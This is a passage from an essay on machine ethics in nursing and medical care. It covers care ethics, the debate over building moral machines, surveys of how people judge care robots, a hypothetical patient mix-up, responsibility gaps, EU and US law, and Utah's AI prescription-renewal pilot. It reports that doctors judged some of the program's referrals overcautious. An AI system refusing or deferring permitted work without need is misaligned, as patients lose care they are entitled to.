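*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* gives a reply that holds whatever engineers achieve. A virtuous person does the right thing for the right reasons, and those reasons are part of how she experiences the situation. A machine that only infers patterns of behaviour has no such experience, even if it acts just as she would.

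Suppose a nurse brings a patient's tablets at ten o'clock because she wants the patient to be comfortable, and a robot brings them at ten because its program set a timer. The patient gets the same visit. Their reasons start to matter when something unexpected happens. If the patient is crying, the nurse's concern will probably lead her to put the tablets down, but the timer won't make the robot do so. A hospital can test for this difference in behaviour. If no test could find any difference, the virtue ethicist might still be right that the robot has no virtue, but that would not be much of a reason to keep it off the ward.

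### How care is given

Coeckelbergh asks whether something would still be missing if robots had every skill of a doctor or nurse. He thinks that it would, because care involves concern for the patient as well as getting things done:

1. Good care requires a carer who feels concern for the patient and shows it.
2. A machine feels nothing.
3. Therefore a machine by itself cannot give good care, even if it makes and carries out the correct decision.

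He compares care with cooking for a friend. The meal satisfies a need, but the way the cook prepares it also expresses affection, and a meal made carelessly from the same ingredients would be worth less. In the refusal case, a robot might correctly decide to come back at ten but announce this in a way that makes the patient feel like an item on a list.

Many people seem to share the worry. *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care* (Gibelli, Ricci and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2014 survey of 27 European countries in which more than half of the respondents strongly opposed receiving care from robots. Few of them had probably encountered a robot, so their views may have changed since.

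The first premise is probably too strong. A nurse at the end of a night shift may feel very little and still look after her patients well. Coeckelbergh accepts that professional carers can't love patients as they love their families. He also says that large institutions made care colder long before robots arrived, and that doctors and nurses had begun to act like robots. The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey, who has doubts about robot care, acknowledges that machines have the advantage of not becoming rude from stress or overwork.

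The words "by itself" also limit the conclusion. Coeckelbergh does not object to a cook using a microwave, and he rejects the choice between human care and machine care because people have always used things to care for one another. De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues (2021), in *What makes AI ‘intelligent’ and ‘caring’?*, similarly propose judging the people and the machine together. If a robot fetches supplies so that a nurse has ten minutes to sit with the angry patient, it has improved the patient's care, although it feels nothing, but if the hospital then employs fewer nurses, the robot has probably made that care worse.

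Some of what care ethicists value does not depend on feelings. Pirni and colleagues describe political theorist Joan Tronto's phases of care: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the person responds. A robot could do some of this by detecting that a patient is thirsty, bringing water and checking whether she drank it. Tronto distrusts general principles, but Pirni and colleagues would add two, autonomy and vulnerability, to guide attention to the individual without dictating what to do. They leave turning these principles into a design to later work.

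### The case against building moral machines

Even if moral machines are possible, they may not be worth building. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the usual reasons for making robots that reason morally without real-time human input, and find all of them too weak.

One reason given for building machines that reason morally is that they are inevitable, because robots are entering hospitals and other places where moral questions arise. Critics reply that a robot in such a place has a moral role only if somebody chose to give it one, and that person could have decided otherwise. For example, Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack, deals with matters of life and death, but the operator still makes the decision. A robot without a moral role doesn't need moral reasoning,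 even if it works in a hospital.

The Andersons reply that they think the need for machine ethics is inevitable, because engineers are already developing autonomous machines whose actions matter morally. They say they never thought it inevitable that machines would take over such roles. Fabio Fossa, one of their co-authors, adds that if a person needs moral judgement to do a task, handing the whole task to an autonomous machine also hands over the judgement. This does not happen with Corti, because the emergency service gave it only part of the operator's task. Another co-author, Adam Poulsen, bases his argument on the shortage of carers. He would let care robots make moral decisions only within set limits, and would not let surgical robots make any.

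A robot that brings tablets must respond when a patient refuses them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could say that it should call a nurse every time, which requires no moral reasoning. This is a good answer on a well-staffed ward, but it works less well in a private home at night, where each call may wake a relative about a vitamin pill. Misselhorn sees the handling of refusals as the main advantage of the Andersons' reminder program, since a device that reports every refusal will call for help too often and one that always waits for the third will call too seldom.

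Another reason for building moral machines is to prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that lawnmowers are dangerous too, and that manufacturers fitted them with guards instead of moral reasoning. They think robots designed to prevent harm should be called safe, because the word "moral" invites users to believe that the machine cares about them. They are right about the word, but the lawnmower comparison doesn't cover every case. A guard barely inconveniences the user, whereas protecting a patient from a missed dose may mean overriding her wishes. If the robot doesn't weigh the harm against her wishes, its designers have to.

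Some machine ethicists hope that a moral robot would refuse to let people misuse it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has been drinking at home with her partner when he becomes violent. She runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects the alcohol and the engine won't start, so a good rule leaves her in danger. This is a strong objection to simple devices, though it could also be a reason to give the car more moral judgement.

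The critics also find it inconsistent to claim both that robots need moral reasoning because they are too complex to predict and that moral reasoning will lead the public to trust them. They doubt that building such robots would teach us much about human morality, since people's judgements depend on emotion, circumstances and evolution as well as ethical theory. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who contributed to the reply, still thinks it is scientifically worthwhile to ask whether a computer can model moral behaviour at all, but he is sceptical about using such machines in the real world.

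Finally, some enthusiasts expect machines to reason better than people because machines are impartial and never tired. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" requires a standard of moral truth, and philosophers don't agree that one exists or that we could know it. This objection is too broad, because it would also prevent a ward sister from saying that one nurse has better judgement than another. They argue more convincingly that people develop moral understanding through practice, and so might lose it if machines made their decisions. A nurse who always saw a program's verdict before she talked to the patient could become worse at handling refusals, even if the verdicts were excellent.

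Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, but would allow academic research to continue. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, weigh both sides and conclude that there are strong reasons to keep developing such machines responsibly. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, observe that neither side explicitly works from a particular school of ethics, and re-examine the dispute from an Aristotelian perspective. The choice matters because an Aristotelian, who sees moral practice as part of a good life, will care more about the loss of moral skill than someone who judges only by results.

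### A machine with the patient's own values

Misselhorn wants care systems to make some moral decisions, but objects to letting ethicists determine what the systems decide. She starts from John Rawls's explanation that reasonable people disagree about morals because the evidence is often complicated, moral concepts are vague, and people weigh values in light of everything they have lived through. She concludes that people have a right to make their own moral decisions. This right has special weight in care because most of the decisions mainly affect the person receiving it. A panel of experts that made these decisions without that person would be acting paternalistically, even if its members all agreed.

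She therefore proposes a moral avatar, a care system that acts on its user's moral outlook. Designers would begin with a list of values from the capability approach, Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's account of what people need to be able to do and be in order to flourish. Interviews with people who need care would make the list more specific. The system would then show each user scenarios in which these values conflict and ask what it should do, for example how soon it should step in if the user hasn't moved for a while, or whether it may send their medical readings to a hospital. It would infer from the answers how the user ranks the values, and it would keep adjusting the ranking as the user used it. The user could overrule the system at any time.

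A woman who cared a great deal about privacy and little about health risks would get a robot that rarely interfered. Her neighbour might have the same illness and the same model of robot, but hers would check on her every hour because she had asked it to.

Misselhorn restricts the proposal to people who are physically frail but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. Most of them would need technical help to set it up. Because the system could misread its user, she insists that the user must be able to correct it. It should monitor itself for faults and switch itself off if it becomes unsafe. She worries that such machines could leave old people isolated, and questions whether automation is the right answer to the shortage of carers when rich countries could admit more people who want to do the work.

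Misselhorn says the avatar acts only when its user cannot, for example when she is about to forget her medicine. This is a fair answer to why someone who can make her own decisions would need a machine to make them, but it complicates her power to overrule the system. Suppose she told the avatar last month to press her about her epilepsy drug. Tonight she has a fever, doesn't know where she is, and orders it to go away. If it obeys, it abandons the values she taught it, and if it doesn't, it overrules her on its own judgement that she is confused. The proposal needs a person who can come and assess her.

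Coeckelbergh has argued elsewhere that people keen to keep their independence misunderstand what matters in care, since all care involves dependence. Misselhorn finds this patronising, and with reason, since an old man who would rather have a machine than a stranger help him to the toilet may understand his situation well.

### Collecting a sample and lifting a patient

*When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) considers the purpose of each activity instead of giving one answer for all of care. A goal-directed activity aims at a result outside itself, as when a surgeon operates to restore someone's health. In a practice-oriented activity, much of the point lies in doing it. Friends who meet for a drink, for example, would not be satisfied if a machine quenched their thirst and passed on their news. Most care activities are of both kinds, so the question is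 whether a robot can take over the goal-directed part without displacing the practice-oriented part.

Collecting urine from children who are having chemotherapy passes this test. The laboratory checks the urine for toxins from the drugs. Nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing, and the toxins can pass through their skin. The child may also be embarrassed. A nurse can pay attention to the child without handling the urine, so the dangerous part can be separated from the care. In van Wynsberghe's design for an imaginary "wee-bot", the robot drives to the room and waits until a nurse confirms that she is there. It then collects the sample from the toilet or waste bin and returns to the nurse, who decides whether to send it to the laboratory or have the robot analyse it. She remains responsible for getting the result to the cancer specialist. The design protects nurses but may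 not save them much time, and a busy hospital would be tempted to drop the requirement that a nurse be present.

Lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair is harder to divide. During the lift, the nurse and patient make eye contact, the nurse can check the patient's physical and neurological condition, and the patient learns whether she can trust the nurse. That trust may later make her more honest about her symptoms and more willing to take her medicine. A robot that takes over the lifting also takes away this contact, so it fails the test for a patient who values that contact.

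Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe do not rule out lifting robots, however. Another patient may see being lifted only as a way of getting to her wheelchair, and prefer a machine to human hands. They consider both views legitimate and would largely leave the choice to the patient, especially at home, though they accept that a nursing home can't follow every preference. They also warn that the choice will exist only if nursing homes continue to employ enough people to lift those who don't want a robot. Their argument is persuasive about contact but less so about the medical check. A patient who prefers the machine still needs somebody to notice if her left leg has become weaker, so the nurse would have to examine her at another time.

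The same analysis applies to the tablet round. Taking the drugs to the ward is goal-directed and easy to separate. Handing them over is more like lifting, since the nurses at the Maugeri hospital use that moment to see how the patient is. A patient who refuses the tablets does so at the handover, where a robot is harder to justify.

### Machines that learn from language

Many of these arguments predate today's language models. When Coeckelbergh wrote in 2015 that machines lacked intuition and judgement, he was thinking of systems that followed rules or learned fairly narrow tasks. A language model can treat a patient's trust as a reason to encourage her in one conversation and a reason to stop in the next, without relying on a list of moral principles or needing anyone to write the exception. Particularism therefore gives no general reason to think such a model must fail.

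A language model may still fail for a similar reason. In the altered puzzles described earlier, models sometimes gave the answer to the familiar version after researchers had changed the detail that mattered. Particularists accuse rule-followers of this kind of insensitivity, and a model can show it by falling back on familiar answers. A model is also harder to correct than a written rule, because its explanations may not show where it went wrong. Misselhorn insists that the moral basis of a care system's decisions should be transparent, and a language model is less transparent than a list of rules.

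Language models also weaken the practice argument a little. They have never nursed anyone, but they have learned from the writings of people who have, so they get some of that experience at second hand, though how much is unclear. Nurses can explain why they left a patient alone until ten o'clock, but they may find it much harder to say how they knew from her voice that she was frightened and not just annoyed. A model that also learned from sound and video might pick up some of this, so that limit may be temporary.

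Coeckelbergh's point about concern still holds, because a system can write kind sentences without feeling anything. Misselhorn compares such output to a chatbot's statement that apples are healthy, which has meaning only because people already use the words that way, and the program has never come across an apple. A patient who hears "I'm sorry you're upset" from a robot may reasonably think someone is worried about her. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins feared that the label "moral" would mislead patients in this way, and a machine that talks well can mislead them without it. Staff should tell her what she is talking to and make sure a person also asks why she is upset.

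## Who decides and who answers when a machine acts on a patient

A hospital that lets a robot respond when patients refuse treatment has to consider what patients and staff will accept from it, as well as what philosophers think. Psychologists have studied what people will accept, using stories very similar to the Andersons' case of the patient who won't take her tablets.

### How people judge a robot that insists

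In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) asked 524 people, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, to judge a carer called Lena, who is either a nurse or a nursing robot depending on the version. Lena looks after a woman at home who has a physical illness but a clear mind, and who refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking the medicine or the harm of not taking it, then either respects the woman's decision or tells her that she will have to take it. Each participant read one of the eight versions and rated Lena from 1 to 7.

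| Rating | Lena respects the refusal | Lena insists |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Participants thought it was more acceptable and much warmer to respect the refusal, but they thought a carer who insisted was slightly more competent and trustworthy. The difference in trust appeared only when Lena had talked about benefits. A hospital that asked patients only whether they trusted its robot might wrongly conclude that the robot should press patients harder.

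Whether Lena was a nurse or a robot made no significant difference to acceptability, but participants held the nurse more responsible (4.44) than the robot (3.30). The questions covered only Lena, so the answers don't show whether participants thought the rest of the responsibility lay with a doctor, the manufacturer or nobody.

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues used a story in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate a patient by force. Across four experiments with 2,150 participants, people preferred nurses who disobeyed, whether human or robot. They judged robots that obeyed more severely than humans who did. This held whether or not the story called the robot competent, whether the patient lived or died, and whether a human or a machine gave the order.

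Soares and colleagues found no such penalty for robots. One likely reason is that their Lena only insisted in words, and people may object more to a robot's force than to its persistence. The samples and wording also differed. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders to protect a patient's autonomy. A hospital could achieve much the same result more simply by never letting a robot medicate anyone by force.

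Few of these participants were patients. Only 11.5 per cent of those who judged Lena had ever needed care at home or similar help. But Laakasuo's team interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, with an average age of 80, and found that autonomy and trust were among their main worries.

Staff seem fairly positive about robots that don't make such decisions. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed 298 people with healthcare experience in the United States, Mexico and Chile short videos of four kinds of robot, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs or helped people walk. Average overall ratings ranged from about 5.5 to 6.6 out of 7, and Americans generally rated the bed robot lowest. Participants in Mexico and Chile liked the robots at least as much as Americans but were less likely to expect to use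 them, perhaps because of the cost.

Many participants wrote that a person should supervise the robots and remain responsible for decisions about patients' health. They were especially doubtful about using robots in psychiatric and children's wards, where patients may not understand what the machine is. One participant imagined a delivery robot taking the wrong drugs to the wrong room and asked, "Who takes the blame?"

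### A wrong face, an accurate record and a sound rule

Suppose a nurse leaves each patient's evening tablet in a cup by the bed, and a robot goes round reminding people to take it. Mrs Adams has epilepsy, but the robot's camera system misidentifies her as Mrs Brown, two beds away, whose tablet is a vitamin. Mrs Brown's record is accurate, and the robot follows a reasonable rule for vitamins, accepting each refusal and alerting a nurse only after the third. When Mrs Adams says she doesn't want her tablet, the robot records a refusal by Mrs Brown without alerting a nurse, and Mrs Adams has a seizure at four in the morning.

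The manufacturer knew nothing about Mrs Adams, but its tests should have shown that the robot sometimes mistakes one person for another. If this happens once in 10,000 reminders, a hospital that gives 200 reminders an evening should expect about seven mix-ups a year. The manufacturer could have made the robot scan a wristband before accepting any refusal and compare its visits with the patient list after each round. That comparison would have shown two visits to Mrs Brown and none to Mrs Adams.

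The hospital could have done the same calculation if it had asked for the error rate. It also knew things the manufacturer didn't, such as how dim the ward is in the evening and how many patients take drugs they can't safely miss. It let the robot rely on a camera even though every patient wore a barcode. If the hospital bought the robot after a good demonstration and never tested it on its own patients, it deserves a large share of the blame.

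The nurse knows both women and would not have confused them. But the robot raised no alarm, and the only trace of the mistake was a note about a vitamin in the wrong patient's file. The nurse might have noticed the full cup if she had walked past the bed. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on whether anyone had told her that the robot could mix patients up, and whether she had time to check. If the hospital had cut the evening staff because it had a robot, she probably didn't have time.

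The rule was right for vitamins, but the person who wrote it assumed the robot would know whose tablet it was. She could have made the rule apply only after a wristband scan. The York researchers compare each rule with what the robot can sense, and that would have been a good time to ask how well it recognises people. Her mistake is easier to excuse if the manufacturer had assured her that recognition was reliable.

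Any of the four could have prevented the seizure with fairly little effort, but each could also have assumed that another had already dealt with the problem.

### Whether a gap in responsibility remains

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and nobody can fully foresee or control what a machine will do after it has learned from experience. Blaming the machine doesn't help either, because it can't feel guilt or make amends.

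Daniel Tigard and other philosophers deny that such a gap exists, and think our ordinary ways of holding people responsible can cope with new technology. The incident supports their view. Although nobody could have predicted Mrs Adams's seizure, anyone who knew the error rate could have predicted about seven mix-ups a year. People who put a machine on a ward knowing this can reasonably be asked to answer for the results.

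Matthias's argument is stronger for a robot that keeps learning after delivery. The robot in the Bogotá heart clinic updated its picture of each patient at every meeting, so its later mistakes depended partly on encounters that neither its makers nor the clinic had chosen, although somebody had still decided to leave the learning on.

Separating blame from the duty to answer also helps. A hospital can promise in advance to explain every incident, compensate the patient and correct the robot, whether or not the hospital was at fault. Mrs Adams's family may still want to know who did wrong, and the answer may be that four people each did a little, but she wouldn't have to settle that question before getting help.

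The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will blame the wrong person. She calls a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In clinical care, that operator is most likely to be a nurse. Participants in the Lena experiment held a human carer more responsible than a robot that did the same thing. This gives some reason for concern, although none of the experiment's stories had a nurse and a robot working together.

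### When to call a person

A robot should hand over to a member of staff if it isn't sure who the patient is, if her record contradicts itself or what she says, or if she may not understand what she is refusing. Even when she clearly refuses a drug, the robot should call a nurse straight away if the drug is important or the robot can't tell whether it is.

These triggers would not have helped Mrs Adams, because the robot detected no uncertainty about her identity. A hospital therefore needs at least one check that doesn't depend on the machine's confidence, such as a wristband scan or asking the patient to say her name.

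The wording of the message can also affect whether a nurse notices that the system has identified the wrong patient. A busy nurse who reads "Mrs Brown has refused her vitamin" may well click "OK" at her desk. She has a reason to look up if the message is "A woman in bed 4 has refused a tablet, and the camera matched her to Mrs Brown", because she knows that Mrs Brown is in bed 6.

Human checks can easily become a formality. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists classified mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and about 46 per cent. The radiologists could examine the images themselves, whereas a nurse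 who approves a robot's message from her desk may not see the patient at all.

The number of requests adds to the problem. A nurse who has approved 50 correct messages in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. A hospital could test for this by occasionally inserting false messages, with safeguards to stop anyone acting on them, and counting how many the staff catch. Without such a test, a high approval rate could mean either that the machine is reliable or that nobody is checking.

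### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest continuing duties for systems it classes as high-risk. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it, as the law does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also classes programs that triage emergency patients as high-risk. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible, which includes helping overseers stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. Hospitals must assign oversight to suitably trained people.

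Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as triage and in August 2027 for medical devices, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Until then, hospitals and patients rely mainly on the older rules for medical devices and personal data.

The Act lists remote biometric identification, which works without people's active involvement, as high-risk, but exempts systems that only verify an identity. A robot that compares a face with the one patient named in the order would probably be exempt, but a camera that identifies everyone on the ward probably would not. Data-protection law separately treats a face template as sensitive, so a hospital needs explicit consent or a specific legal exception to use it.

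The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not ban emotion recognition on patients, but it classes such systems as high-risk and requires whoever uses them to tell the people concerned. The Act does not count pain and tiredness as emotions. A robot that judged from a patient's voice whether she was distressed would therefore fall under these rules, but one that only estimated her pain would not. A ward is also a workplace, so a hospital would need to make sure the robot didn't read the nurses' moods.

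None of this settles who pays for Mrs Adams's injury. A separate EU directive, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets someone injured by a defective robot claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, though they must still show that the robot was defective and caused the harm. The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date.

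In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals, if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. The exemption doesn't cover programs that analyse medical images or advise patients directly. Nor would it cover a robot that decided by itself how to respond to a patient's refusal.

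### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced that a program from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with long-term illnesses. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah can waive only its own rules, though, and its contract with Doctronic leaves federal law in force. By October, the state also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

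The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes the checks in order:

1. The patient opens an account and proves her identity through an outside company that meets a federal standard.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the program compares the name on it with hers.
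3. The program looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national network for prescription data.
4. It asks her about side effects, allergies, other medicines, symptoms and any changes in her health.
5. It sends the renewal to her pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor.

This identity check is much stronger than a quick look through a robot's camera, because the identity document, the label and the pharmacy record come from different places. If the program can't match the patient to the label, it stops and gives her an email address for technical support. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the program refers the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. It also refers cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

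The list of triggers does not include doubts about the patient's capacity. The drugs named in the contract include donepezil and memantine, which doctors prescribe for Alzheimer's disease. Yet the program depends on the patient's own answers, and no step tests whether she can answer reliably. A daughter who manages her mother's tablets might give better answers, but she would presumably fail the identity check.

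The patient's history is the weaker part of the system. Surescripts can show which drugs a patient collected but not why a doctor changed his mind about one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record might add, including recent blood tests, a new kidney disease, a pregnancy, or a note that a doctor has stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active. The state decided not to require access to that record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

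The state mainly argues that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based on their own records. About 22 per cent of adults in Utah also have no regular primary care provider, so a strict rule would exclude many of the people the program could help most. These are good reasons not to compare the program with an ideal doctor. But the state concedes that a full history matters most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient face to face.

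The memo's case also depends partly on the claim that Doctronic's list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The memo then proposes requiring recent blood tests for some drugs on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. For blood thinners, the program would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and send the patient to a doctor if she answered yes to any of these. The state also wants flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, removed from the list.

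Doctors are supposed to review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. After that they would review a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent. (A report in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would mean many more checks.) TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results from the first five months as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out like this:

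| Program's decision | Doctor's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Refer to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Thought this overcautious | 87 |

The 65 renewals are worrying, though they aren't necessarily errors, since a doctor may ask for a blood test that turns out normal. Without prior review, they would have gone straight to the pharmacy, and a later sample of 5 to 10 per cent would include only about three to seven of them. The 655 agreements are also less reassuring than they look, because the doctors judged each case from information that the program had collected. If the program failed to ask about something important, the doctor might not have noticed. A better test would have a doctor interview some of the patients without seeing the program's notes.

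In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The board asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. Officials replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation.

It remains unclear who would answer for a bad renewal. Under the contract, an injured patient can still sue Doctronic. But the state licensing division has agreed not to discipline the company for letting the program authorise renewals. It has also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. A patient could therefore receive a drug under the name of a doctor who has never looked at her case. Doctronic must log the program's decisions, which should help establish what went wrong, but the contract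 excuses it from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds the program to the same standard as a doctor, according to Becker's. Yet state officials found a statement in the company's terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May they proposed deleting the statement and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, still thinks the contract is unclear about the company's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone.
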